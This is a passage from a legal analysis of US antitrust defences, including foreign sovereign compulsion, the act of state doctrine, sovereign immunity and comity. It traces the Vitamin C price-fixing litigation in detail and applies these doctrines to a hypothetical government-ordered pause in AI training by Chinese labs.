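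Finally, the government must have acted as a government rather than as a buyer, seller or investor. A company that takes instructions from a customer or shareholder is in an ordinary business relationship, even if that customer or shareholder is a state. Venezuela's commission regulated oil exports, which is plainly a public function. But if a state investment fund voted its shares in favour of a pause, or a ministry threatened to buy its AI services elsewhere, the lab would face commercial pressure that any large investor or customer could apply. In *Alfred Dunhill v. Cuba* (1976), four Supreme Court justices made a related distinction when they declined to treat a refusal to repay a commercial debt as a sovereign act.

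### How secure is the defence?

The Supreme Court has never decided a case on this ground. In *Continental Ore* the Court noted that nobody had ordered the subsidiary to exclude Continental, which implies that an order might have mattered. Wright described this as dicta, remarks that were unnecessary to the decision and so do not bind later courts. He conceded that the earlier cases alone would have been "scant authority" and relied mainly on the nature of sovereignty.

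The Supreme Court could have settled whether foreign compulsion is a defence in *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), in which American television makers accused Japanese ones of a conspiracy that the Japanese government had allegedly compelled in part. The justices agreed to consider the defence, but decided the case on the weakness of the evidence of conspiracy and did not rule on compulsion. In *Hartford Fire* (1993) they found no conflict between US and British law, because British law did not require the London insurers in the case to do what the Sherman Act forbade. That reasoning suggests that a real requirement would matter, but the Court did not hold that compulsion excuses a firm. Lower courts widely accept the defence in principle, so a lab could raise it with some confidence, though it would have no Supreme Court precedent to rely on.

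The Justice Department and the FTC recognise a limited version of the defence in their 2017 guidelines. They will hold back from a case on this ground only if three conditions hold:

1. The foreign government compelled the anticompetitive conduct, and a company that refused would have faced criminal penalties or other severe sanctions. Encouragement or approval is not enough, however strong the policy behind it.
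2. The company could carry out the order entirely within that government's territory. The agencies do not accept the defence for conduct in the United States.
3. The government gave the order in its governmental capacity and not as a participant in the market.

The agencies also deny the excuse to a company that could have complied with both countries' laws. These conditions are stricter than those in *Interamerican* in at least one respect, because Wright did not make the severity of the sanction a separate test.

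The guidelines give a lab less assurance than a court decision would. By their own terms they create no enforceable rights, and they do not stop private plaintiffs, such as the customers in the example pause, from suing. The agencies can also change their minds. The Justice Department's web page for the guidelines carried no notice of withdrawal in August 2025, but that does not settle whether they remain in force in 2026. In December 2024 the same two agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors without replacing them. A lab that wanted a firmer answer could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement.

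The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, takes a more flexible view in its *Restatement (Fourth) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States* (2018). Restatements summarise the law and do not bind courts, though judges often follow them. Under this one, a court may excuse a violation that a foreign state compelled, or reduce the penalty, to the extent that the statute in question allows. The company must appear likely to suffer severe sanctions for disobeying the foreign state, and it must have tried in good faith to avoid the conflict.

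Under *Interamerican*, a company that proves compulsion has a complete defence and owes nothing. Under the Restatement, the judge has discretion and can consider what the company did to avoid the conflict with US law, such as asking its government for an exemption. Treble damages are mandatory when a private plaintiff wins, so in a suit by customers the judge would in practice mostly have to choose between excusing the lab and awarding full damages, even if a reduced penalty would be an attractive compromise for a lab that was partly willing and partly under orders.

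### The act of state doctrine

When Wright refused to examine the minister's powers, he was applying the act of state doctrine, under which American courts do not invalidate a foreign state's official acts within its own territory. The Supreme Court gave the doctrine its modern form in *Banco Nacional de Cuba v. Sabbatino* (1964), when it declined to judge Cuba's seizure of a sugar company's property. The Court based the doctrine largely on the separation of powers, because judges who rule on foreign governments' acts may interfere with the president's foreign policy. The Third Circuit noted that private companies can also invoke the doctrine.

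Compulsion and act of state often appear in the same case, but compulsion concerns why the company acted, while the act of state doctrine concerns whether the government's act was valid. A company can therefore benefit from one without the other. For example, Congoleum's patents might have been valid without compelling Congoleum to do anything.

In *W.S. Kirkpatrick v. Environmental Tectonics* (1990), the Supreme Court limited the act of state doctrine to cases in which a court must rule on the validity of a foreign government's official act. Kirkpatrick had won a contract to build and equip a medical centre at a Nigerian air force base by arranging bribes for Nigerian officials. A losing bidder sued, and Kirkpatrick argued that the suit would imply that Nigeria's contract was unlawful. The justices unanimously let the suit proceed because the bidder had to prove the bribes but did not need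 the court to declare the contract invalid. The risk that the facts might embarrass the Nigerian government was not enough to bar the suit.

After *Kirkpatrick*, the doctrine would probably give the Chinese labs little protection. Their customers could accept that Beijing's order was valid and still claim damages for the promise the labs made to their rivals. The Ninth Circuit had applied the doctrine more broadly in 1981, when it dismissed a suit against the oil exporters' organisation OPEC, but in that case the governments themselves had set the prices. The doctrine is most useful to a lab when a plaintiff argues that the regulator had no authority to give the order.

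### Which labs could claim immunity?

Foreign sovereign immunity protects a defendant because of its legal status, whether or not a government ordered its conduct. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 generally bars civil suits against foreign states and their agencies or instrumentalities. A company counts as an agency or instrumentality if it is a separate legal entity formed under that state's law and either the state owns most of its shares or it is an organ of the state. In *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003), the Supreme Court held that the state must own the majority itself, not through another company, when the plaintiff files suit.

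A lab owned by its founders, private investors or stock-market shareholders therefore does not qualify through ownership, even if a state fund holds a minority stake. State-owned groups that train their own language models, such as China Telecom, have a stronger claim. But the Chinese state owns the parent company, which in turn owns most of the listed company, so after *Dole* only the parent would qualify through its shares. The listed company would have to prove that it is an organ of the state, which depends on matters such as why the government created it and how closely officials supervise it. A government research institute that trains models would have a better chance of qualifying.

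A state-owned lab could still lose its immunity under the exception for commercial activity. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), a case about government bonds, the Supreme Court held that a state acts commercially when it does the kind of thing private parties do in a market, whatever its purpose. Selling access to a model is commercial in this sense, and a contract with competitors about what to develop most likely is too. If the activity took place abroad, the plaintiff must also show a direct effect in the United States, which under this statute means an effect that follows immediately from the activity. A state-owned lab with paying American customers would probably not be immune, but one that only published free weights might be.

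The ministry that ordered the pause has a stronger claim to immunity than any lab, because only governments regulate industries. Customers could hardly sue the ministry, so they would sue the labs, and the labs would have to argue that the order compelled them to pause. The Supreme Court held in 2023, in a case against the Turkish state-owned bank Halkbank, that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 does not apply to criminal cases and so does not protect a state-owned company from prosecution. The Court left open whether older, judge-made rules of immunity might.

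| Doctrine | Who may invoke it | What the party must show | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign sovereign compulsion | A private or state-owned company that obeyed a foreign order | A government, acting as such, commanded the conduct in dispute within its own territory and could punish refusal | Excuses the company that obeyed |
| Act of state doctrine | Either side in a lawsuit, including private companies | The case turns on the validity of a foreign state's official act in its own territory | The court treats the act as valid, which may or may not end the case |
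| Foreign sovereign immunity | Foreign states, their organs, and companies in which the state itself owns a majority | The defendant has that status and no exception applies, such as the one for commercial activity | Ends a civil suit against that defendant for lack of jurisdiction |

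## What did the Vitamin C case decide about a foreign government's word?

A company that pleads compulsion has to show what foreign law required of it. An American judge is unlikely to know that law, and the foreign government may offer to explain it. In the Vitamin C litigation, which began in 2005, China's Ministry of Commerce told a federal court in New York that it had ordered Chinese manufacturers to fix their export prices. The American buyers suing the manufacturers produced evidence that the companies had done so by choice. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co* (2018) that a judge owes a foreign government's account of its own law "respectful consideration" but does not have to accept it.

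### How the exporters set their prices

By 2001 Chinese suppliers held 60 per cent of the world market for vitamin C, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *In re Vitamin C Antitrust Litigation* (2016). The industry had also become concentrated, with four companies supplying more than 80 per cent of American imports by 2002, according to Animal Science Products' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2022), in which the two American importers who led the case asked for Supreme Court review.

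The exporters worked through the China Chamber of Commerce of Medicines & Health Products Importers & Exporters, an industry body formed in 1989 that had more than 1,100 members. The two sides never agreed on whether it was a trade association or an arm of the Chinese government.

In late 1997 the Chinese authorities issued a notice that called for strict control of vitamin C production and told the chamber to set up a coordination group, which became the Vitamin C Subcommittee. Only members could export. The subcommittee coordinated prices and output, and if a company sold too cheaply, it could cut the company's export quota or take away its right to export. The subcommittee's charter required members to stick to the agreed price and keep it confidential. Even the plaintiffs accept that the companies acted at the government's behest in those years.

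The controls did not stop a price war. The chamber then learned that the European Union was considering an anti-dumping case, which would accuse foreign companies of selling at unfairly low prices. In November 2001 the subcommittee agreed to set an export price of $3 a kilogram and to limit supply from 2002. The chamber announced on its website that the companies had adopted these measures themselves, "without any government intervention". According to the US antitrust complaint, the illegal cartel began in December 2001.

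China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) at about the same time and changed its export rules. In 2002 the trade ministry repealed the 1997 notice, and exporters no longer had to belong to the subcommittee. A new notice introduced a procedure known as verification and chop, a chop being an official seal. As the ministry described it, the procedure worked like this:

1. A manufacturer sent the chamber documents showing how much vitamin C it meant to export and at what price.
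2. The chamber compared the contract price with a minimum that the industry had set "by coordination through the Chamber". The litigation records a floor of $3.35 a kilogram.
3. If the price was at or above the minimum, the chamber put its seal on the contract.
4. The manufacturer could export the goods only under a sealed contract.

The 2002 notice referred to "industry-wide negotiated prices" but did not explain how the industry was to set them, and the parties argued over this for years. Chinese law required a cartel if the companies had to meet and agree on a price. But if the chamber only checked contracts against a price the companies had chosen to agree on, they had formed the cartel voluntarily and the government had only approved it.

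### The ministry's account and the buyers' evidence

American buyers sued in New York, California and Massachusetts, and a judicial panel brought the cases together in one federal court in New York. The manufacturers did not deny that they had coordinated prices and supply. They asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing from foreign sovereign compulsion, the act of state doctrine and comity that Chinese law had required them to coordinate.

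In June 2006 the Ministry of Commerce supported them with an amicus curiae ("friend of the court") brief, which lets an outsider offer the judges information or argument. The ministry was the first Chinese government body to file one in an American court. It said that it was China's highest authority on foreign trade and that the chamber regulated vitamin C prices and output under its supervision. It also said that companies had to agree on the price the chamber used, so all legal vitamin C exports were sold at a coordinated price. The ministry repeated its position in written statements in 2008 and 2009.

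The ministry also said that phrases in the Chinese documents such as "industry self-discipline" and "voluntary restraint", which seem to describe a free choice, are terms of art. It said officials use them when they expect companies to pursue the government's goals by regulating themselves, and keep stronger measures in reserve in case the companies do not.

The buyers replied that the ministry had identified no law or regulation ordering the companies to agree on prices, and they pointed to the chamber's own announcement about the absence of government intervention. They also had a 2002 statement to the WTO, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Who Interprets Foreign Law in U.S. Federal Courts?* (2018), in which China said that it "gave up export administration" of vitamin C. The buyers also had evidence that some companies had exported without the seal or sold below $3.35, apparently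 without consequences, which suggested that the rule was not really binding. At other times the companies had agreed on prices well above the floor, which the rule did not require.

Shen Sibao, a law professor and the manufacturers' own expert, reported in 2009 that Chinese officials often give instructions in internal documents, orally or even by telephone, and that these bind a company as much as any written law if they come from someone with authority over it. This could explain why nobody had found a written order to fix prices. But if Shen was right, a judge could not learn what Chinese law required just by reading notices, and the buyers later cited his evidence to argue that courts must look at what officials had told the companies and whether the officials enforced it. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, observed in *Animal Science Products,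 Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co* (2018) that Shen had reduced Chinese law to a set of commands within a hierarchy, and doubted that China wanted to present itself to the world that way.

### Two district judges and a jury

Judge David Trager refused to dismiss the case in November 2008 because the record was "simply too ambiguous" to rule out that the companies had acted voluntarily. They might have been performing a government function, following government directives as private citizens, or acting without any constraint. He was particularly concerned that they might have made their own choices and then asked the government to approve them. He let the case go on to discovery, when each side can demand documents and testimony from the other.

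Trager died in January 2011, and Judge Brian Cogan took over the case. In September 2011 Cogan accepted what the ministry had told the court about its relationship with the chamber, but he declined to adopt its interpretation of Chinese law because he thought it had not addressed critical provisions of the verification system that undermined its reading. He also considered other evidence, including testimony from the buyers' expert on Chinese law, and concluded that Chinese law had not compelled the companies' conduct at any point in the period, which left the case to a jury.

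Only Hebei Welcome and its parent, North China Pharmaceutical Group, continued to defend the case after the other manufacturers settled, according to CPI, a competition-law publication. In March 2013 the jury found both companies liable under Section 1. The court awarded the buyers about $147 million, according to the Second Circuit, and permanently barred the two companies from further violations.

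Animal Science Products gives the award more exactly as $147.8 million after trebling, while Clarke puts the verdict at $153 million. The jury may have found a loss of more than a third of the $147.8 million, because courts ordinarily triple the jury's figure before subtracting what other defendants have paid to settle.

### The 2016 appeal

In September 2016, three and a half years after the verdict, a three-judge panel of the Second Circuit unanimously threw it out and ordered the trial court to dismiss the complaint. Judge Peter Hall's opinion relied on comity. His analysis began with whether the companies could have obeyed both countries' laws, so he first had to decide what Chinese law required.

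Hall held that an American court is "bound to defer" when a foreign government takes part in a case and gives a sworn account of its own law that is reasonable in the circumstances. He found the ministry's account reasonable because, he wrote, it would be nonsensical for a government to make exporters respect a negotiated price if it had not directed anyone to negotiate one. That is a fair reading of the 2002 notice, but the notice could also describe a government that stamped contracts at whatever price the industry had chosen to agree on, which was Trager's concern.

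Hall then set aside three of the buyers' arguments. He thought it irrelevant whether the companies had helped to bring about the Chinese rule, because lobbying by insurers doesn't change what American insurance law requires. He also disregarded the evidence of weak enforcement, because a law that requires factory workers to wear safety masks still requires them when employers ignore it and go unpunished. And he gave little weight to the prices above the minimum, since the companies could not have obeyed both countries' laws even if they had charged exactly the minimum.

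These arguments would be less convincing under the compulsion defence, which depends partly on whether the company helped procure the order and what penalty it faced for refusing. Hall treated compulsion as a separate issue and did not rule on it. He was asking whether two sets of rules conflicted, and the pressure on individual companies mattered much less to that question.

In a footnote, Hall called Cogan's and Trager's treatment of the evidence careful and thorough, and wrote that their approach would have been "entirely appropriate" if the Chinese government had not appeared in the case. The buyers therefore lost a nine-figure judgment mainly because the ministry had sent a brief. In another footnote, Hall wrote that deference might be inappropriate in future cases if a government could cite no document or legal source for its interpretation.

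Clarke noticed that the rule covered sworn accounts, but the ministry had not given one. It had relied on briefs and letters and had refused to let any of its officials testify, as Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg later remarked in the Supreme Court's opinion.

### The 2018 ruling

The buyers asked the Supreme Court to review three issues, but it took only the issue of deference, on which the appeals courts disagreed. According to Clarke, the Second and Ninth Circuits treated a foreign government's statement as conclusive, while several other circuits gave it less weight. Ginsburg wrote the 12-page opinion for a unanimous Court (Howe, 2018, *Respectful consideration but not deference required on foreign law questions*).

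Her starting point was Rule 44.1 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. American courts once treated foreign law as a fact that the parties had to prove. According to *Respectful Consideration*, a student-written article in the Columbia Law Review, a jury under this approach might have to decide what a foreign statute meant, judges could not research the law themselves, and an appeals court could correct only a clear error.

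Rule 44.1 changed this in 1966 by making foreign law a question of law. A judge may now consider "any relevant material or source", even if no party submitted it or the ordinary rules of evidence would exclude it, and an appeals court can look at the question afresh. A judge who had to accept any plausible brief from a foreign government could not weigh other sources as the rule allows. The Second Circuit had looked only at the ministry's brief and the sources it cited, and not addressed the buyers' evidence.

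But Rule 44.1 does not specify how much weight to give the government's view. Ginsburg relied on comity to conclude that judges should consider carefully what a foreign state says about the meaning of its own laws, but are not bound to adopt its view or to ignore other material. She compared this to how federal courts treat state law. A federal court must follow Ohio's highest court on the meaning of Ohio law, but it only has to give respectful consideration to the opinion of Ohio's attorney general. The ministry was in much the same position as the attorney general, because it was an official body giving its view of the law rather than a court deciding it.

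Ginsburg also had to deal with *United States v. Pink* (1942), the precedent Hall had mainly relied on. In 1918 the Soviet government had nationalised Russia's insurance companies, one of which had assets in New York. The Supreme Court accepted as conclusive a Soviet declaration that the decree covered property abroad. In Ginsburg's view, *Pink* did not create a general rule. The United States had asked for the declaration through diplomatic channels, nothing suggested that it contradicted earlier Soviet statements, and the expert evidence agreed with it. The case also predated Rule 44.1. Clarke goes further and thinks *Pink* was hardly about comity. Nearly all of the opinion concerns whether New York could obstruct a settlement the president had reached with the Soviet government.

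The Court listed five considerations for deciding how much weight a foreign government's statement deserves, rather than setting a formula. The record in the Vitamin C case included material relevant to each.

| Consideration | Evidence in the Vitamin C case |
|---|---|
| The statement's clarity, thoroughness and support | The ministry attached the regulations it cited, but none expressly ordered the companies to agree on prices, and Cogan found that it had passed over important provisions |
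| Its context and purpose | The ministry was trying to help Chinese companies defeat a lawsuit |
| The transparency of the foreign legal system | Trager considered Chinese law less transparent than American law, and Shen described binding orders by telephone |
| The role and authority of the body or official making it | The ministry regulates China's foreign trade and had overseen the chamber |
| Its consistency with the government's past positions | China had told the WTO that it had given up export administration of vitamin C |

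The ministry does well on authority but badly on consistency, and transparency is harder to assess. When a legal system is opaque, outsiders need the government's explanation more but are less able to check it. Hall had treated the differences between the Chinese and American systems as a reason to defer, but a sceptical judge could treat the opacity as a reason to look for other evidence. The Court did not say which approach it preferred.

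The Court was clearer about statements a government makes for a lawsuit. Ginsburg saw "cause for caution" when a government has made conflicting statements or offers its account during litigation, in a passage that appears in Constitutional Law Reporter's *Courts Must Give “Respectful Consideration” to Foreign Governments’ Interpretations of Own Laws* (2018). Almost any ministry that writes to an American court on behalf of its own companies does so during litigation, so the court may give more weight to what the ministry told others before the lawsuit than to its brief.

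In the example pause, Chinese diplomats might assure other governments that China's labs had stopped training voluntarily. If a ministry later told the court that it had ordered them to stop, the customers would cite the diplomats' assurances as evidence against that claim, much as the vitamin buyers cited the WTO document.

### Should a court take a government at its word?

The best argument for deference is that foreign governments know their own law because they write and apply it, while a judge in Brooklyn may be reading a translation of a term that has no American equivalent. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1923 that a legal system looks from outside "like a wall of stone", with every part level with the others, but that people who grow up within it know which parts matter and what everyone takes for granted.

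*Respectful Consideration* opens with a case that shows what can go wrong when a court does not defer to a foreign government. In 1999 American officials seized a shipment of spiny lobster tails from Honduras. The importers went to prison for up to eight years under an American statute that bans imports of wildlife taken in violation of foreign law. On appeal, the Honduran government pointed out that its courts had declared one of the Honduran laws void, that another had been repealed years earlier, and that the last, as officially interpreted, did not cover what the importers had done. The appeals court still upheld the convictions.

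Honduran officials had earlier assured the trial court that the same laws were valid, so this argument for believing Honduras is weaker than it looks. Even if judges had been bound by a foreign government's word, they would not have known which of the two statements to follow. Under the considerations in the 2018 ruling, they would at least have asked which officials had authority to interpret the law and what support they offered.

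China's main argument was about respect between states. The ministry told the Supreme Court that anything less than conclusive deference would be "profoundly disrespectful" and could cause an international incident. China's embassy had already complained to the State Department in April 2014 about how American courts were treating its position. Hall took these protests seriously and added that the United States would expect foreign courts to respect its own explanations of American law.

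But the United States did not want the rule that Hall had adopted on its behalf. The U.S. Department of Justice (2018) filed briefs in *Animal Science Products* in November 2017 and March 2018, and the government's lawyer argued on the buyers' side. BNN Bloomberg's *Supreme Court Backs Trump, Vitamin Purchasers in China Clash* reported that the administration took no position on what Chinese law required but wanted courts to have broad latitude to decide. This considerably weakens the diplomatic argument, because the executive branch conducts foreign relations and would have to deal with any retaliation, yet it preferred to let judges question a foreign government's statement.

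Ginsburg answered the point about reciprocity similarly, noting that the United States has not historically argued that foreign courts must accept its account of American law. The ministry's lawyer could not name any country that followed the rule he was proposing, and Justice Elena Kagan asked him how it could be the only way to show respect if no other nation was known to follow it. Clarke, who had co-written a brief to the Court supporting the buyers, called the ministry's warnings exaggerated because many American courts had been giving foreign governments respectful but not conclusive deference for years, apparently without incident.

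At the U.S. Supreme Court's argument in *Animal Science Products, Inc., et al. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co., Ltd* (2018), Justice Neil Gorsuch asked why a foreign agency should get less deference than an American one. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts then accepted an American agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Michael Gottlieb, for the buyers, replied that *Chevron* had preconditions, and that the Court would have to invent rules for deciding which part of a foreign government had authority to interpret its law. The comparison no longer helps foreign governments, because the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024 and American agencies no longer get that deference themselves.

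Clarke also conceded it was entirely possible that the ministry had told the American courts the truth and that China had misled the WTO. This complicates the buyers' strongest evidence, because the inconsistency shows that at least one statement needs explaining but doesn't show which one is false. China had a motive to mislead on both occasions, since it wanted the WTO to believe it had liberalised its trade and the court to believe it still gave its exporters orders.

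The Supreme Court's approach still seems better than the Second Circuit's. Under Hall's rule, a government could shield its companies from liability after the fact by giving any reasonable account of its law, even if it had never compelled them to do anything. That would defeat the purpose of the compulsion defence. Respectful consideration burdens an honest government much less, because if it really gave an order, there should usually be some evidence of it besides a brief written for the lawsuit.

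### What the Court left undecided

Kristen Eichensehr, then a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought the decision gave judges important guidance but left significant questions open. In her paper *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd* (2019), she noted that the Court had not explained where the phrase "respectful consideration" came from. She compared respectful consideration to the standard in *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), which gives an American agency's interpretation only as much weight as its reasoning and consistency justify. Scholars disagree about whether *Skidmore* is a form of deference, and she expected the same debate about respectful consideration.

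Some justices had doubts about the wording. Justice Stephen Breyer asked how deferring to a reasonable interpretation differed from giving it respectful deference, and he worried that people would smile if the Court sent a case back over that difference. Chief Justice John Roberts observed that people who begin "with all due respect" are usually about to say you are wrong. Since the 2018 ruling, judges can reject a ministry's account, but they have little guidance on how good their reasons must be. *Respectful Consideration* therefore proposes a more structured test, under which courts would openly weigh the effects on foreign policy.

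The Court did not decide whether Chinese law had required the companies to fix prices. The evidence that Trager and Cogan had relied on was "at least relevant", as Howe reported, but Ginsburg left the Second Circuit to decide how much weight to give it. Breyer had gone into the argument unconvinced by the buyers. He had asked his clerk to search the record for evidence that an exporter could lawfully sell below the agreed price, and the clerk had not found much. Gottlieb answered that the record contained documents on what exporters had actually done. Breyer's doubts suggest that even a judge who owed the ministry no deference might have agreed with its reading of Chinese law.

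Breyer asked Gottlieb what the Chinese rules allowed, and Gottlieb answered partly with evidence of how exporters behaved. Rule 44.1 lets a judge consider both kinds of evidence, but neither the rule nor the Court's ruling settles which one counts when they conflict. The Court also did not consider Shen's claim that an official can make law by telephone, a claim that would matter a great deal to a Chinese lab that had stopped training after a call from a regulator.

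The ruling also did not change the compulsion defence. Clarke wrote that there was "no question" that the manufacturers would have escaped liability if the government had mandated the cartel. The Congressional Research Service wrote more cautiously that a mandate may excuse a violation and that the ruling did not change this, although it might lead judges to examine a claimed conflict more critically. That caution seems justified, because no court in the case had held that a real mandate would be a complete defence. The Supreme Court set aside the 2016 judgment and returned the case to the Second Circuit, which again ordered its dismissal in 2021, this time over one judge's dissent.

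## When will a US court dismiss an antitrust case out of respect for another state?

A Chinese lab that could not prove compulsion might still escape the customers' lawsuit through comity dismissal, in which a US court declines to hear a case because another state's interests outweigh those of the United States. In the Vitamin C litigation, the Second Circuit overturned the buyers' $147.8 million award on this ground in 2016 and, after the Supreme Court sent the case back, again in 2021.

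Comity dismissal and the compulsion defence usually start from the same fact, that a foreign law required what US law forbids. When a company pleads compulsion, the court considers the company's own situation, including what its government would have done to it for refusing. A judge deciding whether to dismiss for comity must still weigh the foreign state's interests against American ones after finding that the two states' laws conflict. A company can therefore win on comity without having faced serious punishment at home, but the result is harder to predict.

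William Dodge, a law professor who has twice asked the Supreme Court to review the comity abstention doctrine, distinguishes two versions of it in the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Cert Petition Challenges Second Circuit’s Comity Abstention Doctrine* (2022). In adjudicative comity, a US court defers to a foreign court, and several circuits allow this only if the foreign court is already hearing a parallel case. In prescriptive comity, a US court declines to apply US law out of respect for foreign law. The Chinese labs would need prescriptive comity because nobody is suing them in China in the example pause.

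### From a lumber dispute to ten factors

Courts began weighing foreign interests systematically after *Timberlane Lumber Co. v. Bank of America* (1976). Timberlane claimed that Bank of America and others had conspired to stop it from milling lumber in Honduras and exporting it to the United States, partly by bringing proceedings in the Honduran courts. The trial judge dismissed the case, and the Ninth Circuit revived it.

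In the opinion on Timberlane's appeal, which Justia reproduces, Judge Herbert Choy called the effects test "incomplete" because it leaves out other nations' interests. Almost anything that affects American foreign trade also affects the trade of some other country, perhaps much more. Choy therefore proposed a three-step test. A court first asks whether the conduct had, or was meant to have, some effect on American foreign commerce, and then whether the effect was large enough to injure the plaintiff. If both are true, it asks whether American interests are strong enough, compared with those of other states, to justify applying US law. The trial court dismissed Timberlane's case again, and in 1984 Judge Sneed upheld the dismissal under Choy's test.

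Choy had listed seven factors for the third step. In *Mannington Mills* (1979), the dispute over flooring patents, the Third Circuit drew up a list of ten:

1. How far US law conflicts with foreign law or policy.
2. The nationality of the parties.
3. How important the conduct in the United States was compared with the conduct abroad.
4. Whether a remedy is available abroad, and whether litigation is pending there.
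5. Whether the defendants meant to harm or affect American commerce, and whether the effect was foreseeable.
6. How the case might affect foreign relations if the court hears it and grants relief.
7. Whether relief would force a party to break one country's law or leave it under conflicting requirements.
8. Whether the court can make its order effective.
9. Whether the United States would accept a similar order from a foreign court in similar circumstances.
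10. Whether a treaty with the affected nations has addressed the issue.

Neither court assigned weights to the factors, so two careful judges could apply the same list and reach opposite results. This soon happened in an insurance dispute.

### The London reinsurers

In the Supreme Court case *Hartford Fire Ins. Co. v. California* (1993), nineteen states and many private plaintiffs accused American insurers and London reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers) of conspiring to force certain insurers to change the terms of their policies. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday*, also by Dodge, the reinsurers had allegedly refused to cover some American environmental risks, which drove policies covering those risks off the market.

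The trial judge, William Schwarzer, applied the *Timberlane* factors and dismissed the claims because he found that the conflict with English law and policy outweighed everything else. The Ninth Circuit applied the same factors and reversed him, agreeing that the conflict favoured dismissal but finding that every other factor weighed against it.

The Supreme Court kept the reinsurers in the case by five votes to four. The British government had told the Court that Parliament regulated the London market comprehensively and that the reinsurers' conduct was perfectly consistent with British law and policy. Justice David Souter, writing for the majority, said there is no "true conflict" between two states' laws if a company can comply with both, even if its own state has a strong policy of permitting or encouraging what it did. He found no true conflict in this case, so he did not have to decide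 whether a court may ever dismiss an antitrust case on grounds of comity.

Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, would have dismissed the claims. He presumed that Congress does not intend its statutes to exceed international law's limits on a state's power to regulate. He took those limits from the American Law Institute's Restatement of 1987, which listed factors much like those in *Timberlane*. The reinsurers were British and had acted mainly in Britain, which had a strong interest in regulating them. He considered the American interest slight because Congress had largely exempted insurance from antitrust law.

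Dodge, who worked on the case as a clerk to Justice Harry Blackmun, shows that Scalia quoted the Restatement selectively. Its first factor covers both where the activity took place and where its effects fell, but Scalia quoted only the words about the activity. The second covers connections to the people a law protects as well as to those it regulates, and he quoted only the part about those it regulates. Read in full, both factors partly supported applying US law. Scalia later turned against this kind of balancing. In 2005 he called case-by-case adjustment of a statute's reach "a recipe for endless litigation and confusion".

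Souter treated comity as a possible reason for a court to decline a case that the Sherman Act covers, whereas Scalia used it to decide whether the Act covers the case. The Second Circuit later combined Souter's requirement of a true conflict with Scalia's use of comity to interpret the statute.

### How the Second Circuit read Chinese law in 2021

The 2018 ruling allowed the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit to disagree with China's Ministry of Commerce, provided it gave the ministry's account respectful consideration. Judge William Nardini, writing for a two-judge majority, still concluded that Chinese law had required the vitamin C exporters to fix prices.

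Nardini first separated true conflict from compulsion, which the trial court had treated as the same thing. The test in *Hartford Fire* is whether foreign law "requires" the conduct, with no mention of penalties. In his view, comity means respect for what a state enacts, so judges should take foreign law "at face value" and disregard how harshly the state punishes violations. He added that a true conflict can exist even if the law leaves companies some choice about how to comply, whereas compulsion covers only what the government actually forced them to do.

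This choice of method meant that most of the buyers' evidence no longer helped them. Judge Brian Cogan had found no compulsion because the Chinese authorities had enforced the rules inconsistently, the sanctions did not look severe, and the companies had profited from the arrangement, but Nardini considered these points largely irrelevant.

Nardini concluded that the Chinese rules, on their face, obliged the manufacturers to agree on prices. The 2002 notice, which set up the system of stamping export contracts, required the industry's chamber of commerce to send customs and the ministry "industry-wide negotiated prices". It also described the system as helping the chambers to coordinate export prices. The chamber had told its Vitamin C Subcommittee to "coordinate and guide" the export business.

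Nardini found support in the industry's records. The chamber tracked each company's export volume and average price and reminded members to carry out their agreements strictly. In 2003 the subcommittee's secretary general, Qiao Haili, reported to the ministry that coordination had raised export prices significantly. But Qiao also asked for legislation defining the chambers' legal status and for government help in asserting their authority, because he feared that the rules would otherwise become a formality that only honest companies followed. Nardini took this as a sign that the ministry expected Qiao to bring his members into line. It seems at least as natural to read it as a complaint that the chamber could not make them obey.

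The ministry's own statements came last, and Nardini assessed them against the Supreme Court's five considerations:

- **Clarity and support.** The ministry had described repealed rules as if they were still in force, but he thought this damaged only its claim about compulsion. Its account of mandatory coordination was coherent and drew on the regulations.
- **Context and purpose.** He took the account "with more than a grain of salt", because China wanted to protect its companies from a large judgment. He nevertheless gave some weight to the fact that China had never before appeared officially in an American court.
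- **Authority.** The ministry was China's highest authority on foreign trade, which counted considerably in its favour.
- **Transparency.** He found this inconclusive, because the opacity of Chinese law could count for or against deferring to the ministry.
- **Consistency.** Nardini thought China's statement to the WTO about giving up export administration might have meant only that the ministry had handed control to the chamber. He also found it entirely plausible that China had exaggerated its reforms to the WTO.

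He reasoned that even a contradiction would undermine only the claim that the government had coerced the companies. He accepted that the contract stamp enforced a minimum price of $3.35 a kilogram and nothing higher. But he held that the law also required companies to coordinate the prices they actually charged, although this requirement apparently had no similar enforcement.

The manufacturers did not always agree. A meeting in November 2002 ended without a consensus, and each company quoted its own price. In June 2003 six manufacturers settled on $9.20, but within weeks all of them had undercut it. Nardini thought that the system had worked imperfectly but that the instructions were clear.

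Companies had also been free to leave the subcommittee since 2002, but Nardini held that any manufacturer that left would still have had the general duty to coordinate. Because price-fixing is illegal per se in the United States, the companies could not have obeyed both countries' laws, so he found a true conflict.

### Weighing the remaining factors

In *Hartford Fire*, the Supreme Court ended its comity analysis once it found no true conflict between US and foreign law. The Second Circuit reads that decision as making a true conflict necessary for dismissal but not sufficient, so Judge Nardini also considered the other *Mannington Mills* factors, which he condensed to five.

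The companies were Chinese and acted in China, which favoured dismissal. The prospects of enforcing the judgment and the availability of remedies elsewhere did not weigh heavily either way. Chinese law requires courts to refuse a foreign judgment that violates China's sovereignty, security or public interest, and China would probably go on setting minimum prices regardless. But treble damages would probably deter these companies if anyone could collect them. The United States could also seek a remedy at the WTO.

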